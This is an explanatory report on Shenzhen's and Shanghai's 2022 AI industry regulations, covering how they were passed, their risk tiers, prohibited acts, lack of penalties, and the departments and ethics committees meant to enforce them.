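# The 2022 AI Regulations of Shanghai and Shenzhen: What They Require and Who Enforces Them

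## How Shenzhen and Shanghai came to pass AI regulations, 2021–2022

In August and September 2022, Shenzhen and Shanghai became the first Chinese cities to pass laws devoted to artificial intelligence. Shenzhen, the technology hub next to Hong Kong where Tencent and Huawei are based, adopted the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) on 30 August. Shanghai followed on 22 September with the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). Both English titles come from translations by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre. The Shanghai government has published its own translation, the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality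 on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2022).

Both regulations mainly promote the AI industry, and they list at length how the city will supply AI companies with computing power, data, money and skilled people. Each also has provisions on risk and ethics and orders the creation of an AI ethics committee. In Shenzhen's law, the governance chapter takes up ten of the 73 articles.

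### Why a city can make such a law

A people's congress is the legislature at each level of Chinese government. It usually meets in full once a year, and between sessions its standing committee, a smaller permanent body, does most of the law-making. The standing committee passed the AI law in both cities. Each law is a local regulation, which applies only within the city and ranks below the statutes of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, and the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet.

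Shanghai has this power because it is one of four cities that the central government administers directly, which gives it the rank of a province. China's Legislation Law, which divides up law-making powers, lets provincial legislatures regulate subjects that national law does not yet cover, except those reserved for national law, such as crime, the basic rules of taxation and the deprivation of personal liberty. If a national law later takes effect, any local provision that conflicts with it loses its force.

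Shenzhen can pass two kinds of local regulation. Ordinary ones need approval from the standing committee of Guangdong's provincial legislature, and in 2022 the Legislation Law confined them to matters such as urban management, environmental protection and historic preservation. A law to promote AI would have fitted awkwardly under those headings. But Shenzhen is also a special economic zone, one of the areas that China opened around 1980 to test market reforms, and in 1992 the national legislature's standing committee gave the city a wider power to pass special economic zone regulations. These must respect the constitution and the basic principles of national laws and administrative regulations, but they can vary the details of those laws and regulations. They apply only inside the zone, which has covered the whole city since 2010.

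The difference appears in the first article of each Chinese text. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022) is based on the relevant national laws and administrative regulations, while the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022) is based on their "basic principles" (基本原则). CSET's English translation omits "basic principles", so a reader relying on the translation alone would think the two cities had the same powers.

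Shenzhen may not have needed much of this extra room. The official explanation that the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress issued with the law identifies no national rule that the law sets aside. For penalties, the law refers to the Civil Code and to national statutes on security, personal information and consumer rights.

### The national background

China had no national law on AI in 2022, which left a gap for the cities to fill, but it did have national policies. In 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called for laws, regulations and ethical norms to support the growth of AI (published in English by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy). In 2021 a national expert body, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial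 Intelligence, which were meant to steer research and use in a responsible direction. Shenzhen's drafters cited both. They also pointed to the policies and laws on data sharing, data security and privacy that China had been issuing since 2015, but none of those dealt with AI as an industry. According to the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, no Chinese law had yet defined "AI" or "the AI industry", and scholars did not agree on a definition either.

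### Shenzhen: a request from the centre, then fourteen months in the legislature

The push for Shenzhen's law came from Beijing. In October 2020 the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued a five-year reform plan for the city. It required Shenzhen to take the lead in exploring emerging fields, listing AI first, then self-driving vehicles, big data, biotechnology, health and information services. The law's drafters read this as a reason to use Shenzhen's legislative power as a special economic zone to test legislation for the rest of the country.

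The city government then included the AI law in its 222 key tasks for 2021, as China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) reports, and called it a key legislative project alongside a law on the cell and gene industry. A draft went to the legislature for review on 28 June 2021. The Star's *Shenzhen, China's Silicon Valley, plans to turbocharge local AI development*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post report, highlighted the draft's promises of faster routes to market for AI products and better access to public data.

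The bill included several features of the final law from the start. The legislature's announcement of 29 June, summarised in DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021), mentioned trials for low-risk products, a new system of industry statistics and a municipal AI ethics committee.

It is unclear who wrote that first draft. China Briefing refers only to "policymakers". The official explanation names neither a drafting department nor the person who presented the bill, and the English-language reports of 2021 and 2022 do not identify them either. The city's industry department is an obvious candidate because the law puts it in charge of the sector, but this is a guess.

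The standing committee published the draft on 14 July 2021 and took comments until 30 July. The vote came thirteen months after comments closed. Two summaries of the draft help show some of what changed in that time, though both are paraphrases in English.

Shenzhen's final text defines AI more briefly than the draft did. The draft, as translated in China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), defined AI as an ability to research and develop the "theories, methods, technologies, and applications" that simulate and extend human intelligence by collecting and analysing outside data. The final text drops research and development and defines AI as the simulation, extension or expansion of human intelligence by computers, or by equipment under their control, that sense their surroundings, acquire knowledge and make deductions.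 The drafters say they defined AI "from a technical point of view", starting from the State Council's 2017 plan and borrowing from a national guideline on AI ethics risks and a Guangdong provincial plan.

The final law also lacks the draft's article on scope. That article covered AI research in the city and the use of AI in products and services, according to a second DataGuidance notice, also titled *Shenzhen* (2021). Its omission probably matters little in practice, since the main duties still fall on anyone "engaged in AI research and application".

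The change with most bearing on safety concerns risk assessment. DataGuidance lists five kinds of ethical risk that the draft told developers and users of AI to evaluate:

- AI whose behaviour and influence go beyond what people had planned for, understood and could control
- unreasonable use, including abuse and misuse
- harm to basic rights such as property, privacy and personal rights
- judgments about particular groups that damage fairness
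- damage to social trust and social values

The final law keeps a duty to assess risk but replaces the list with four broad interests that an AI product might harm: national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. Most of the old items fit under those headings, but loss of control fits less easily. Companies no longer have to examine it as a named risk, though the law keeps a general principle that AI should be "secure and controllable". The official explanation gives no reason for the change.

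The standing committee passed the law on 30 August 2022 and published it on 5 September. It took effect on 1 November.

The explanation is the fullest account of why the city wanted the law. The first of its three reasons is to follow national strategy, including the 2020 reform plan and instructions from Xi Jinping. The second is industrial. The city wanted to become "the world's leading bastion of the AI industry" and thought that legislating first would help. Only the third concerns governance. AI had raised problems of security, privacy and fairness, and the city wanted to be the first to offer a Chinese approach to them. The drafters described the balance they wanted as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation".

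The details reflect the same priorities. The drafters report that statistics were among the problems companies and industry groups most wanted solved. The national industry classification did not include AI, regions counted AI companies in different ways, and Shenzhen had no agreed method of its own, so nobody could reliably say how large the city's industry was. The drafters also worried about weak basic research. On regulation, they wrote of holding to a "bottom line" while leaving the industry enough flexibility and space to grow. This fits the law, which has one chapter on governance and four on research, infrastructure, applications and support.

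### Shanghai: from plan to law in seven months

Shanghai started later and moved much faster. The city had already made AI one of its three leading industries, alongside integrated circuits and biomedicine. On 27 December 2021 its industry department, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, issued a five-year plan for the AI sector, *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021). According to the plan, the city had 1,149 key AI companies at the end of 2020. Its aim was to build an AI "highland" with international influence, and the city's AI law used the same phrase nine months later.

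Shanghai's AI regulation first appeared on the public agenda on 16 February 2022, when Lu Weidong, director of the municipal Bureau of Justice, presented the year's legislative plan. Lu said the regulation was meant to help the city become a globally influential centre of scientific and technological innovation (Cao, 2022, *Shanghai unveils new legislation plan*). Cao counts 66 laws and regulations in the plan, while China Banking News (2022) counts 33 "official items". The larger figure may include projects at an earlier stage, but neither outlet explains it. Zhu (2022), in *Artificial intelligence on the agenda of local legislation*, links the AI item to the city's general five-year plan for 2021–2025, which lists the AI industry among its priorities.

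China Banking News identifies the document as the municipal government's legislative work plan, not the legislature's. This suggests that a government department prepared the bill, most likely the industry department, which had just written the sector plan. No official notice or press report found for 2022 confirms this or names the person who presented the bill to the standing committee.

By early September the legislature had released a draft for comment until 13 September. The only account found of its contents is MLex's *China's Shanghai issues draft measures for public consultation to boost AI industry* (2022), a one-paragraph summary from a regulatory news service. The draft favoured AI chips, software frameworks, robots, connected vehicles, drones and unmanned ships, and it proposed testing several of them in the Pudong New Area, a large district in the east of the city. It also provided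 for a regulatory sandbox (a supervised space where companies can try products under looser rules), an AI ethics committee and stronger ethics rules for developers.

The standing committee passed the law on 22 September, nine days after comments closed. The law kept both the sandbox and the ethics body, according to *Shanghai municipal legislature rolls out regulation to promote AI industry development* (2022), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, which calls the ethics body an "expert committee". The report also mentions protections for the elderly, disabled people, women and minors. The law lets city departments list minor infractions that will not lead to administrative punishment, a provision that Wang (2022) highlights in *Shanghai heads for AI high ground*. MLex's summary mentions neither the protections nor the lists, but it is too short to prove that they were late additions,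 and nine days left little time for rewriting.

The law took effect on 1 October, nine days after the vote. Shanghai's legislature has explained its motives less fully in public than Shenzhen's has. The main statement comes from Yan Rui, director of legal affairs at the standing committee, who is quoted in the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Industry dynamics of September 2022* (2022). Yan called the regulation a promotion law that relies on both the market and an active government and uses incentives to drive the industry's growth. Yan also described it as the city's second regulation on the digital economy, after one on data. The quoted remarks do not mention risk or ethics. The commission published them alongside figures showing the sector's rapid growth. The output of Shanghai's larger AI companies reached 305.68 billion yuan in 2021, 17.2% more than the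 year before and 2.28 times the 2018 level.

### Which law was first

Both cities have claimed to have China's first AI law. The official explanation of Shenzhen's law calls it the country's "first special legislation for the AI industry", and Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) used nearly the same words. South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub with special guideline* called it the first local regulation dedicated to AI development. Shanghai's industry department and Xinhua described the Shanghai law as the first at provincial level.

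These claims are compatible. Shenzhen passed its law 23 days before Shanghai did, so its law was China's first local AI regulation. Shanghai's was the first passed by a provincial-level legislature, a rank Shenzhen's legislature does not hold. Wang's version, that Shanghai's was the first "at provincial or municipality level", is right only if "municipality" means the four cities directly under the central government, not cities in general. Shanghai could also have claimed the first such law in force, because its law took effect a month before Shenzhen's, which took effect two months after it was passed.

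## What the 2022 texts require on risk and ethics

Shenzhen's governance chapter has ten articles (63 to 72), and Shanghai's has seven (64 to 70) of the 72 in its law. Only three of Shenzhen's articles (69, 71 and 72) directly put duties on the people who make or use AI, compared with four of Shanghai's (67 to 70). Shenzhen's other seven set out principles, create the ethics committee, invite the public to report violations, or give tasks to officials and industry bodies.

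The rest of each law supports the industry. Besides computing power, data and money, both cities promise to help skilled staff with things like housing and their children's schooling. Both tell public bodies to be early users of AI. Shanghai lets government buyers purchase innovative products without a public tender, with approval. Shenzhen can fund several teams at once to pursue different technical approaches, then give more to those that do well.

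A few rules among these promotional articles bear on risk. Article 33 of Shenzhen's law, for example, requires anyone in AI research or application to de-identify personal data before passing it to others, unless other laws provide otherwise. CSET's translation uses "anonymize", but the Chinese text from the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress uses the less strict term "de-identify" (去标识化). Someone with additional information can trace de-identified data back to a person, which should be impossible with anonymised data.

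### Risk tiers without definitions

Both laws classify AI by risk and plan tighter control of riskier AI. Under Article 65 of the Shanghai law, the city manages high-risk products and services through a list and reviews their compliance, on the principles of necessity, legitimacy and controllability. Article 66 of the Shenzhen law calls for advance assessment and "risk warning". For medium and low risks, both laws call for disclosure beforehand and some follow-up afterwards. Shanghai calls the follow-up "control" (控制), which suggests that officials can intervene, while Shenzhen calls it "tracking" (跟踪), which may only mean monitoring, but neither law defines the term it uses.

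Shanghai's regulations probably require high-risk products themselves to be put on a list. The city's own translation for the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress says that these products "shall be placed under list management", and the Chinese word, 清单, is an ordinary word for a list. CSET's translation, which the online archive of AI laws AGORA carries in full as *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022), instead has "checklist-style management", which sounds like a set of requirements for companies to tick off.

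Neither law defines what makes a product high-risk. Shenzhen gives officials some factors to consider: the level of risk, the setting where the AI is used, and how widely its effects reach. It also grades "applications", while Shanghai grades "products and services", so the same face-recognition software could fall into different tiers in Shenzhen depending on whether it unlocks a phone or picks people out of a crowd. Shanghai gives no criteria. Its ethics expert committee is responsible for assessing AI that affects life, health and public safety, which hints that the drafters considered AI in those fields dangerous, but Article 65 does not link the tiers to them.

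Article 66 also does not specify whether a company must do the advance assessment itself or wait for the government to do it. Neither law specifies whether disclosure goes to the regulator or to the public, or what happens to a product that fails its review. Both leave the details to implementing measures that the city government will write separately, and neither sets a deadline. Without those measures, the tiers are little more than a plan. *深圳发布2026年度立法工作计划及重大行政决策事项目录* (樊, 2026) lists drafts from Shenzhen's 2026 legislative plan, and none of them are such measures. In July 2026, *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (看看新闻Knews, 2026) still described Shanghai's tiers in the wording of the 2022 law.

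### Prohibited acts

The lists of prohibited acts are more concrete, and they do not depend on the tiers.

| Subject | Shanghai, Article 67 | Shenzhen, Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Products or services that endanger national security or public security | Products or services that endanger national security or the public interest |
| Personal harm | Products or services that endanger users' personal safety or property | Products or services that endanger physical or mental health |
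| Privacy | Products or services that infringe privacy or rights in personal information | Infringing privacy or rights in personal information |
| Discrimination against users | Ethnicity, race, sex, age, occupation, religious belief | Race, sex, nationality, ethnicity, religious belief |
| Consumers and competition | Price discrimination or consumer fraud by algorithm; monopoly or unfair competition | Price discrimination or consumer fraud by algorithm, based on users' habits, preferences or ability to pay |
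| Deep synthesis | Acts that the state prohibits | "Prohibited" acts |
| Other | Breaches of laws, regulations, public order and good morals | Breaches of laws, regulations and ethical safety norms |

The lines on deep synthesis (using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video, as in deepfakes) add little, because both cities only forbid using it for things that are already forbidden. Some differences between the two lists could matter in a real case. Shenzhen's line on health covers mental harm and protects anyone, whereas Shanghai's line on safety protects only "users", which may not cover a pedestrian hit by a driverless car. Shanghai's list covers property damage and anti-competitive conduct, which Shenzhen's does not mention.

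The lists of discrimination grounds in both regulations are probably not exhaustive. In the Chinese texts from the Shanghai and Shenzhen Municipal People's Congresses, each list ends with 等, which usually means "and so on", so a court or regulator could add a ground that the list does not name. Both CSET translations omit the word, which makes the lists look complete in English. The Shanghai government's English version also omits it, as does a second translation of the Shenzhen law, AGORA's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), which does not name its translator.

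Shenzhen also requires more on ethics than Shanghai does. Shanghai asks those who develop or use AI only to "enhance their ethical awareness" (增强伦理意识), as CSET correctly translates it. The Shanghai government's own translation is misleading because it says they must "observe ethical standards". Shenzhen's Article 72 requires people working on AI to comply with ethical safety norms, which the city's ethics committee is supposed to help write. Breaking such a norm is the last item on Shenzhen's list of prohibited acts.

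### Penalties

Neither law creates its own penalties. Violations of Shenzhen's list of prohibited acts are punishable only under the Civil Code and other national laws. A company that breached an ethical norm without breaking any of those laws would therefore violate Article 72 but face no penalty.

Shanghai's Article 67 sets no penalty and does not refer to another law for one. The Shanghai law mentions administrative penalties only in a provision for waiving them. National law still applies to companies in Shanghai, however, and Article 64 requires city departments to inspect and supervise the use of AI in accordance with the law.

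Article 70 of Shenzhen's law encourages people and organisations to report violations, including breaches of ethical norms, to the city's industry department or to industry bodies. Shanghai's law has no equivalent.

### Assessing products and explaining algorithms

Shenzhen requires more of companies before anything goes wrong. Under Article 72, anyone engaged in AI research or application must review their products and services for possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order and personal rights. In the Chinese text, this means checking a product's possible effects against ethical and security norms and assessing the risks. The translation in AGORA is clearer about this than CSET's, which says they shall "review ethical and security norms" and could suggest that companies are to examine the norms themselves.

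This duty to assess is probably the most usable duty in either law, because it applies at every level of risk and so doesn't depend on anyone defining the tiers. It is also easy to ignore. The article does not say when a company must do the assessment, what it must write down or who gets to see the result. The penalty clause does not clearly cover the duty either, because it applies to violations of "the preceding paragraph" (前款), which contains the prohibited acts, and the duty to assess comes one paragraph earlier. A lawyer might argue that skipping the assessment breaches "relevant laws and regulations" and so falls under the last prohibited act. Even then, the punishment would have to come from some national law.

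Article 69 adds that AI companies in Shenzhen must write compliance with ethical norms into their professional codes and train their staff in ethical risks and the law.

Shanghai imposes no general duty of self-assessment. Article 16 encourages companies or outside bodies to test and evaluate algorithm models. If a model affects the public interest, the city encourages those responsible to send the evaluation report to the industry department and other regulators. The industry department is also to "explore" a filing system for evaluated models. These provisions are in an article about promoting trade in algorithm models, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of buyers as well as the public.

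The same article covers explanations. Shanghai encourages the makers of models that affect the public interest to explain them in terms the public can understand. Shenzhen makes explanation an obligation in Article 71, which says that providers "shall" (应当) explain algorithms used in public decision-making, or in business areas that involve the public interest, in a way that helps the public understand them.

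Shenzhen's rule is stronger, but Shanghai's is more specific, because it states that an explanation should cover the algorithm's basic principles and purpose. Shenzhen's rule does not specify any content, so a paragraph on a website might be enough. It also does not define "public interest". Article 71 gives no one the right to an explanation of a particular decision. Someone turned down for public housing by an algorithm could perhaps point to a general description of the system, but could not use the article to demand the reasons for the refusal.

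### Shanghai's rules on biometrics, work and public services

Shanghai's governance chapter ends with three articles on specific uses of AI, and Shenzhen's chapter has nothing like them.

Article 68 covers biometric identification, such as face or fingerprint recognition. Companies that offer it or supply the technology behind it must adopt "secure and controllable" safeguards and set up systems for managing their algorithms. The city's internet regulator and other departments must tighten supervision of biometric information. The article does not cover where companies may use face recognition or whether they need consent, so any such limits must come from other laws.

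Article 69 applies to employers that use AI to help manage discipline, schedule work, recruit or decide on promotions. They must follow the law and ethical norms, must not set discriminatory conditions, and must protect workers' lawful rights.

Shanghai's Article 70 requires those who provide AI-based public services to consider the needs of elderly and disabled people, women and minors, and to offer "necessary alternatives" (必要的替代方案). A staffed counter beside a face-scanning machine would be one. The duty covers only public services, so a private shopping app would not have to offer an alternative. Shenzhen's closest provision, Article 42, promises support for AI products that protect children, the elderly, disabled people and other groups, but it does not require anyone to keep a non-AI option available.

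### Where the laws loosen control

Both cities also wanted new products in use quickly, and they included ways to relax the rules. Article 44 of Shenzhen's regulation lets companies test or pilot a low-risk AI product that has no national or city standard yet, as long as it meets advanced international standards or specifications. The permission does not extend to areas that involve national security, the public interest or people's physical safety.

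In its official explanation, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress describes this as part of a new market access system that would build on the risk tiers. That design makes sense, but it leaves Article 44 with the same gap as Article 66, because a company cannot be sure that its product is "low-risk" when no one has defined the term. The public interest exception is also vague enough that it could exclude many products if officials read it broadly.

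Shanghai has three regulatory tools. The first is the regulatory sandbox. The law requires the city only to "explore" it, along with tiered governance, and does not specify who may enter, for how long, or which rules would be relaxed.

The second is a negative list, which sets out what people may not do and leaves everything else open. Article 9 encourages all AI innovation that national or city rules do not expressly prohibit, and directs the industry department to explore such a list for AI research, application and other fields. CSET's translation for the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress calls it a "negative checklist". The list would reassure companies working on anything outside it, but the city could also use it to name kinds of AI research it will not allow. Nothing else in either law comes as close to a ban on particular research. The instruction to "explore" (探索) a list does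 not commit the department to either use.

The third device is a list of minor offences for which the authorities impose no administrative penalty (不予行政处罚清单). Article 65 says that city departments "may" draw up such a list and deal with the offenders through criticism, guidance and formal talks. CSET translates the term as a "list of non-administrative penalties", which wrongly suggests a new set of penalties.

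Weng Guanxing, a Shanghai lawyer whom Wang quotes, defended this leniency by describing research as "a process of constantly making mistakes and distinguishing right from wrong". That is a reasonable argument for research, but Article 65 covers minor violations throughout the development of the AI industry, and it mentions production and business operations. A laboratory that makes a mistake in an experiment is in a different position from a company that sells a faulty product to the public. The article sets one limit by requiring the departments to act "in accordance with the law" (依法), so they presumably cannot excuse an offence that national law requires them to punish.

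### A hiring tool under both laws

If a company used software to rank job applications and it gave older applicants lower scores, the software would count as AI in both cities. Shanghai's law expressly includes machine learning and natural language processing, and Shenzhen's definition is broad enough to cover software that learns to judge applications. It is impossible to say whether the software would be high-risk in either city.

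In Shanghai, Article 69 covers recruitment and forbids employers to set discriminatory conditions. It protects "workers" (劳动者). Job applicants are not yet on the staff, but a rule about recruitment would make little sense if it left them out. The meaning of "set" is harder to determine. An employer that tells the software to reject everyone over 45 has plainly set a condition. If the software favors younger applicants because it was trained on past hiring records, the employer may not have set one, and the text does not make clear whether the article applies.

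The company that sold the software falls under Article 67, which forbids products that discriminate against users because of their age. Neither law defines "user" (用户). In the ordinary sense, the user is the employer, who bought and operates the tool, and the tool does not discriminate against the employer, so Article 67 would not help the applicant. The answer might change if applicants uploaded their CVs to a recruitment website that ranked them, because they would then be using the service themselves. A regulator could also decide that "user" includes anyone the product assesses, which would fit the rule's purpose better than its wording.

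The applicant's case is weaker in Shenzhen. The law has no article on employment, and its discrimination list omits age. The applicant would have to argue that 等 ("etc.") allows age to be included and that an applicant is a user. A foreign applicant marked down for nationality would not need the first argument, because Shenzhen's list, unlike Shanghai's, includes nationality. The duty to assess risks suits the case better, since it covers harm to "personal rights" without mentioning users, and a proper assessment should reveal that the software marks older people down. The duty to explain algorithms would probably apply if the employer were a government body, but perhaps not if it were a private firm.

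Even if an applicant won all these arguments, neither law itself sets a penalty. Shanghai's text provides none for breaches of Article 67 or Article 69. Shenzhen's refers to national laws and does not name employment law among them, though that list also ends in 等 ("etc."), so it may not be exhaustive.

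## The departments, committees and officials in charge

In both cities, the department that promotes the AI industry also helps supervise it. In Shanghai this is the Economy and Informatization Commission, and in Shenzhen it is the Industry and Information Technology Bureau. Each is its city's "main oversight department" (主管部门) for AI, the department the law puts in charge of the industry.

### How the cities divided the work

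The overlap between promoting AI and overseeing it is clearest in Shenzhen. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress made the bureau responsible for "implementing, coordinating, and supervising" the development of the AI industry. The bureau writes the city's AI development plan and must publish a yearly progress report. It gives companies money to modernise with AI. It also does the ethics committee's daily work and receives complaints about AI companies, which may include companies it has funded.

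The bureau also has growth targets. Its action plan of March 2025 aimed for more than 3,000 AI companies in the city by 2026, according to Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology news site. Shenzhen Daily's *Govt., corporate officials discuss SZ's AI future* (2024) reports that the city had 1,646 at the end of 2023, though the two counts may use different definitions of an AI company. Strict supervision could make this target harder to reach.

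The arrangement has practical advantages, because an industry department already knows the companies and its staff probably understand the products better than a new regulator's would. But neither law separates promotion from supervision inside the department or assigns an outside body to check how well it supervises.

Shanghai's commission has a softer mandate. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress told it to plan, implement, coordinate and promote the industry's development, but did not mention supervising companies. The commission's role in controlling risk comes mainly from the loosely worded articles on algorithm evaluation and the negative list.

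Article 6 of the Shenzhen law lists 19 other departments, from education to urban management, and directs them all to handle AI work within their existing responsibilities. Article 6 of the Shanghai law instead gives four departments their own tasks. The table combines Article 6 with later articles that add to a department's role.

| Department | Shanghai | Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Plans, coordinates and promotes the AI industry | Implements, coordinates and supervises its development |
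| Cyberspace (the internet regulator) | Network security, online content, biometric services | No separate task |
| Science | Basic research, key technologies, better "governance of AI technologies" | Basic research, project funding, studies of AI's effects on society |
| Market regulation | Standards, testing, certification, product quality | AI and data standards |
| Public security (the police) | Rules for road tests of connected vehicles, written with the industry and transport departments | No separate task |

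The fourth Shanghai department with its own task is the development and reform department, the city's economic planner, which coordinates major projects and AI infrastructure. Under Article 6, seven other departments, including health, education and national security, are also to produce policies that promote AI. In the city's English translation, the police are not among these seven and appear only in the article on vehicles.

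Since neither law creates its own penalties, each department has to rely on laws it already enforces. If a household robot caught fire in Shanghai, the case would probably go to the market regulator, which supervises product quality. If a company leaked its customers' face scans, the internet regulator would be the obvious choice. But Shanghai's Article 64 does not name the departments that must carry out security inspections, so two departments could each leave a difficult product to the other. Article 5 of Shenzhen's law partly addresses this problem by requiring the city government to set up a mechanism for coordinating both the development and the security of AI.

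Shanghai's internet regulator has taken on more of the safety work than one would expect from the 2022 law alone. It handles the filing of large AI models, which is required nationally, and has advised more than 100 companies individually on compliance. These details come from an April 2026 article in the state magazine Outlook Weekly, which appears in English as Fudan University's *Advancing AI as a "Nascent Industry"* (2026).

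### What each ethics committee is supposed to do

The Shanghai ethics expert committee has six duties under Article 66. The Shenzhen ethics committee has five under Article 65, plus a catch-all for "other proper activities".

| Subject | Shanghai ethics expert committee | Shenzhen ethics committee |
|---|---|---|
| Writing norms | Leads the drafting of AI ethics guidelines | Studies what the norms should be and builds a system to manage them |
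| Judging risk | Assesses potential risks in key areas such as life, health and public safety | Analyses how data and algorithms affect information rights, social ethics and jobs |
| Guiding companies | Encourages them to explore their own ethics systems | Publishes practice guidelines, white papers and examples of good company practice |
| Checking companies | No duty | Assesses and supervises whether they follow the norms |
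| Research and debate | Guides research on AI ethics and promotes participation in debates in China and abroad | No duty |
| Advice | Offers ethics consulting and advises government departments | No duty |
| Public education | Runs activities to raise awareness | No duty |

Shanghai's committee is advisory. It can warn that a medical AI system looks dangerous, but the law does not require the company or any department to act on the warning or reply to it.

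The law gives Shenzhen's committee no means to "assess and supervise" companies, although having that role makes it look stronger. Article 65 does not let it demand documents, enter a company's premises or stop a product. The industry bureau does the committee's daily work, so bureau staff would probably do most of the assessing and supervising. That dependence would make it hard for the committee to act as an independent check on the bureau.

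The official explanation of the Shenzhen law describes this body as "a dedicated AI governance institution" with the job of coordinating AI ethics across the city. The body's second duty, building a management system for ethical norms, fits that ambitious role better than occasional advisory work would.

Neither law specifies how many members its committee has, who appoints them, how long they serve, or what happens when a member has a stake in a company under discussion. Judging by its name, Shanghai's committee must consist of experts, but Shenzhen's could consist entirely of officials.

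### The expert committees Shanghai already had

Article 7 of Shanghai's law requires an AI strategy advisory committee, with members from universities, research institutes, companies and other organisations, to advise on major decisions about the industry. A committee with almost the same name had been advising the city since at least 2019, although Science and Technology Daily's *Shanghai Rolls out Regulations to Boost AI Development* (2022) reported that the city "will set up" the committee.

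*The Expert Meeting on Strategic Consultation of Artificial Intelligence in Shanghai*, an undated document from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, describes a meeting of an expert committee held before that year's World AI Conference, an annual event in the city. It calls the committee an important think tank for AI strategy.

The committee met again on 26 February 2022, ten days after the AI law appeared in the city's legislative plan. The vice mayor, Zhang Wei, called for efforts to advance local AI legislation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Special Meeting of Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Strategy Consulting Expert Committee* (2022). The commission's head, Wu Jincheng, put better governance first among three priorities for the next stage and described it as a foundation for the industry's growth. The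 members present, who advised the city about AI, included the mathematician E Weinan and two founders of face-recognition companies that the coming law would regulate, Tang Xiao'ou of SenseTime and Zhu Long of Yitu.

On 2 July 2019 the city launched a second committee, built on the strategy committee, to deal with risk. This AI industry security expert committee covered both security and safety, which share a word in Chinese (安全). The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019) lists long-term planning, the evaluation of major projects and safe practice in key areas among the committee's subjects. He Jifeng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was the director, and Jiang Changjun, then president of Donghua University, was the deputy director. A cybersecurity research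 institute, not the commission, provided the secretariat.

On its first day, the security committee published an "initiative" with eight aims, including clear responsibilities, privacy, fair algorithms and peaceful use. According to *Shanghai moves to beef up online security*, from the local news outlet SHINE, the initiative called for stronger data protection law in AI applications, algorithms that people can interpret, and prudence in military uses of AI. It did not bind companies, but it covered much of what one would expect in the guidelines that Article 66 later called for. The committee also invited companies and researchers worldwide to submit papers and case studies on AI security.

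He and Jiang both attended the strategy committee's February 2022 meeting as members. So when the law passed that September, Shanghai already had a group of experts who had worked on AI risk, and it could have appointed them to the new ethics committee.

### No public record of either ethics committee

It is unclear whether Shanghai ever appointed anyone to its ethics expert committee. No public record found in Chinese or English lists a founding date, a member or a publication for the committee.

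The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025), issued on 10 July 2025, lists "establishing an AI ethics expert committee" among the city's key actions on governance. This is the closest thing to evidence that the committee exists, but it could mean that the city had set up the committee, was doing so or intended to. The same sentence lists revising the 2022 AI law. Outlook Weekly's account of that law, published nine months later, mentions no revision, so the list may mix finished work with plans. The magazine's section on AI governance in Shanghai does not mention an ethics committee either, although it covers the law, model filing, a compliance centre for companies and several international bodies.

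A search found no public record that Shenzhen formed its committee. The lack of records is slightly more significant in Shenzhen's case because publishing is one of the committee's duties. A working committee should have produced at least one set of guidelines or a white paper in four years, but none has been found.

The committees may still exist, since a city can appoint advisers without announcing it and a committee may work through internal documents. But a company would have found little public information about whom to consult or which local ethical norms to follow.

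### Shenzhen's 2024 plan for science ethics

On 9 November 2024 the general office of the Shenzhen city government issued *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* (2024), a plan to strengthen ethics governance across science and technology, including AI, medicine, farming, food, financial technology and other fields. The plan overlaps with much of the AI ethics committee's remit but does not mention the committee.

The plan follows the rule that whoever is in charge of a field supervises it (谁主管,谁监管), so the science bureau leads on the ethics of AI research and the industry bureau on the ethics of the AI industry. A body drawn from several departments, with its office in the science bureau, coordinates the system, and a new expert committee is to advise on major decisions. The 2022 law had given the daily work on AI ethics to the industry bureau alone, so the plan moved part of it to a department with less responsibility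 for the industry's growth.

The split is easy to apply to a university laboratory or a finished product, but harder for a company that trains a new model, since that work is both research and industry. The plan gives no rule for such cases, though the coordinating body could presumably settle them.

Institutions that work on sensitive AI research are to set up their own ethics committees and register them on a national platform. The leader of an AI project and their institution should sign an ethics commitment before the city approves funding. Under the plan, departments are also to explore review and supervision by level of risk, an idea already in the 2022 law, and to inspect on site where needed.

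The plan goes further than the AI law on penalties. Departments, funders or employers can order a correction, halt the work, take back funding, withdraw awards or bar someone from publicly funded research for a time, though they must act under existing laws and rules. Several of these penalties would hurt a scientist who depends on grants far more than a chatbot company that takes no public money.

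The plan gave departments and districts until June 2025 to build their ethics systems. It also called for a city ethics platform by the end of that year, which would offer review, risk monitoring, training and advice on both AI and medicine. It suggested that an existing body, such as the city's biomedical ethics review committee, host the platform. The plan gave no role to the city's AI ethics committee, which is odd if the committee was active in 2024.

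### The officials

At least three people have led the Shanghai commission since 2019. Official English translations use "chairman" for the post in some years and "director" in others.

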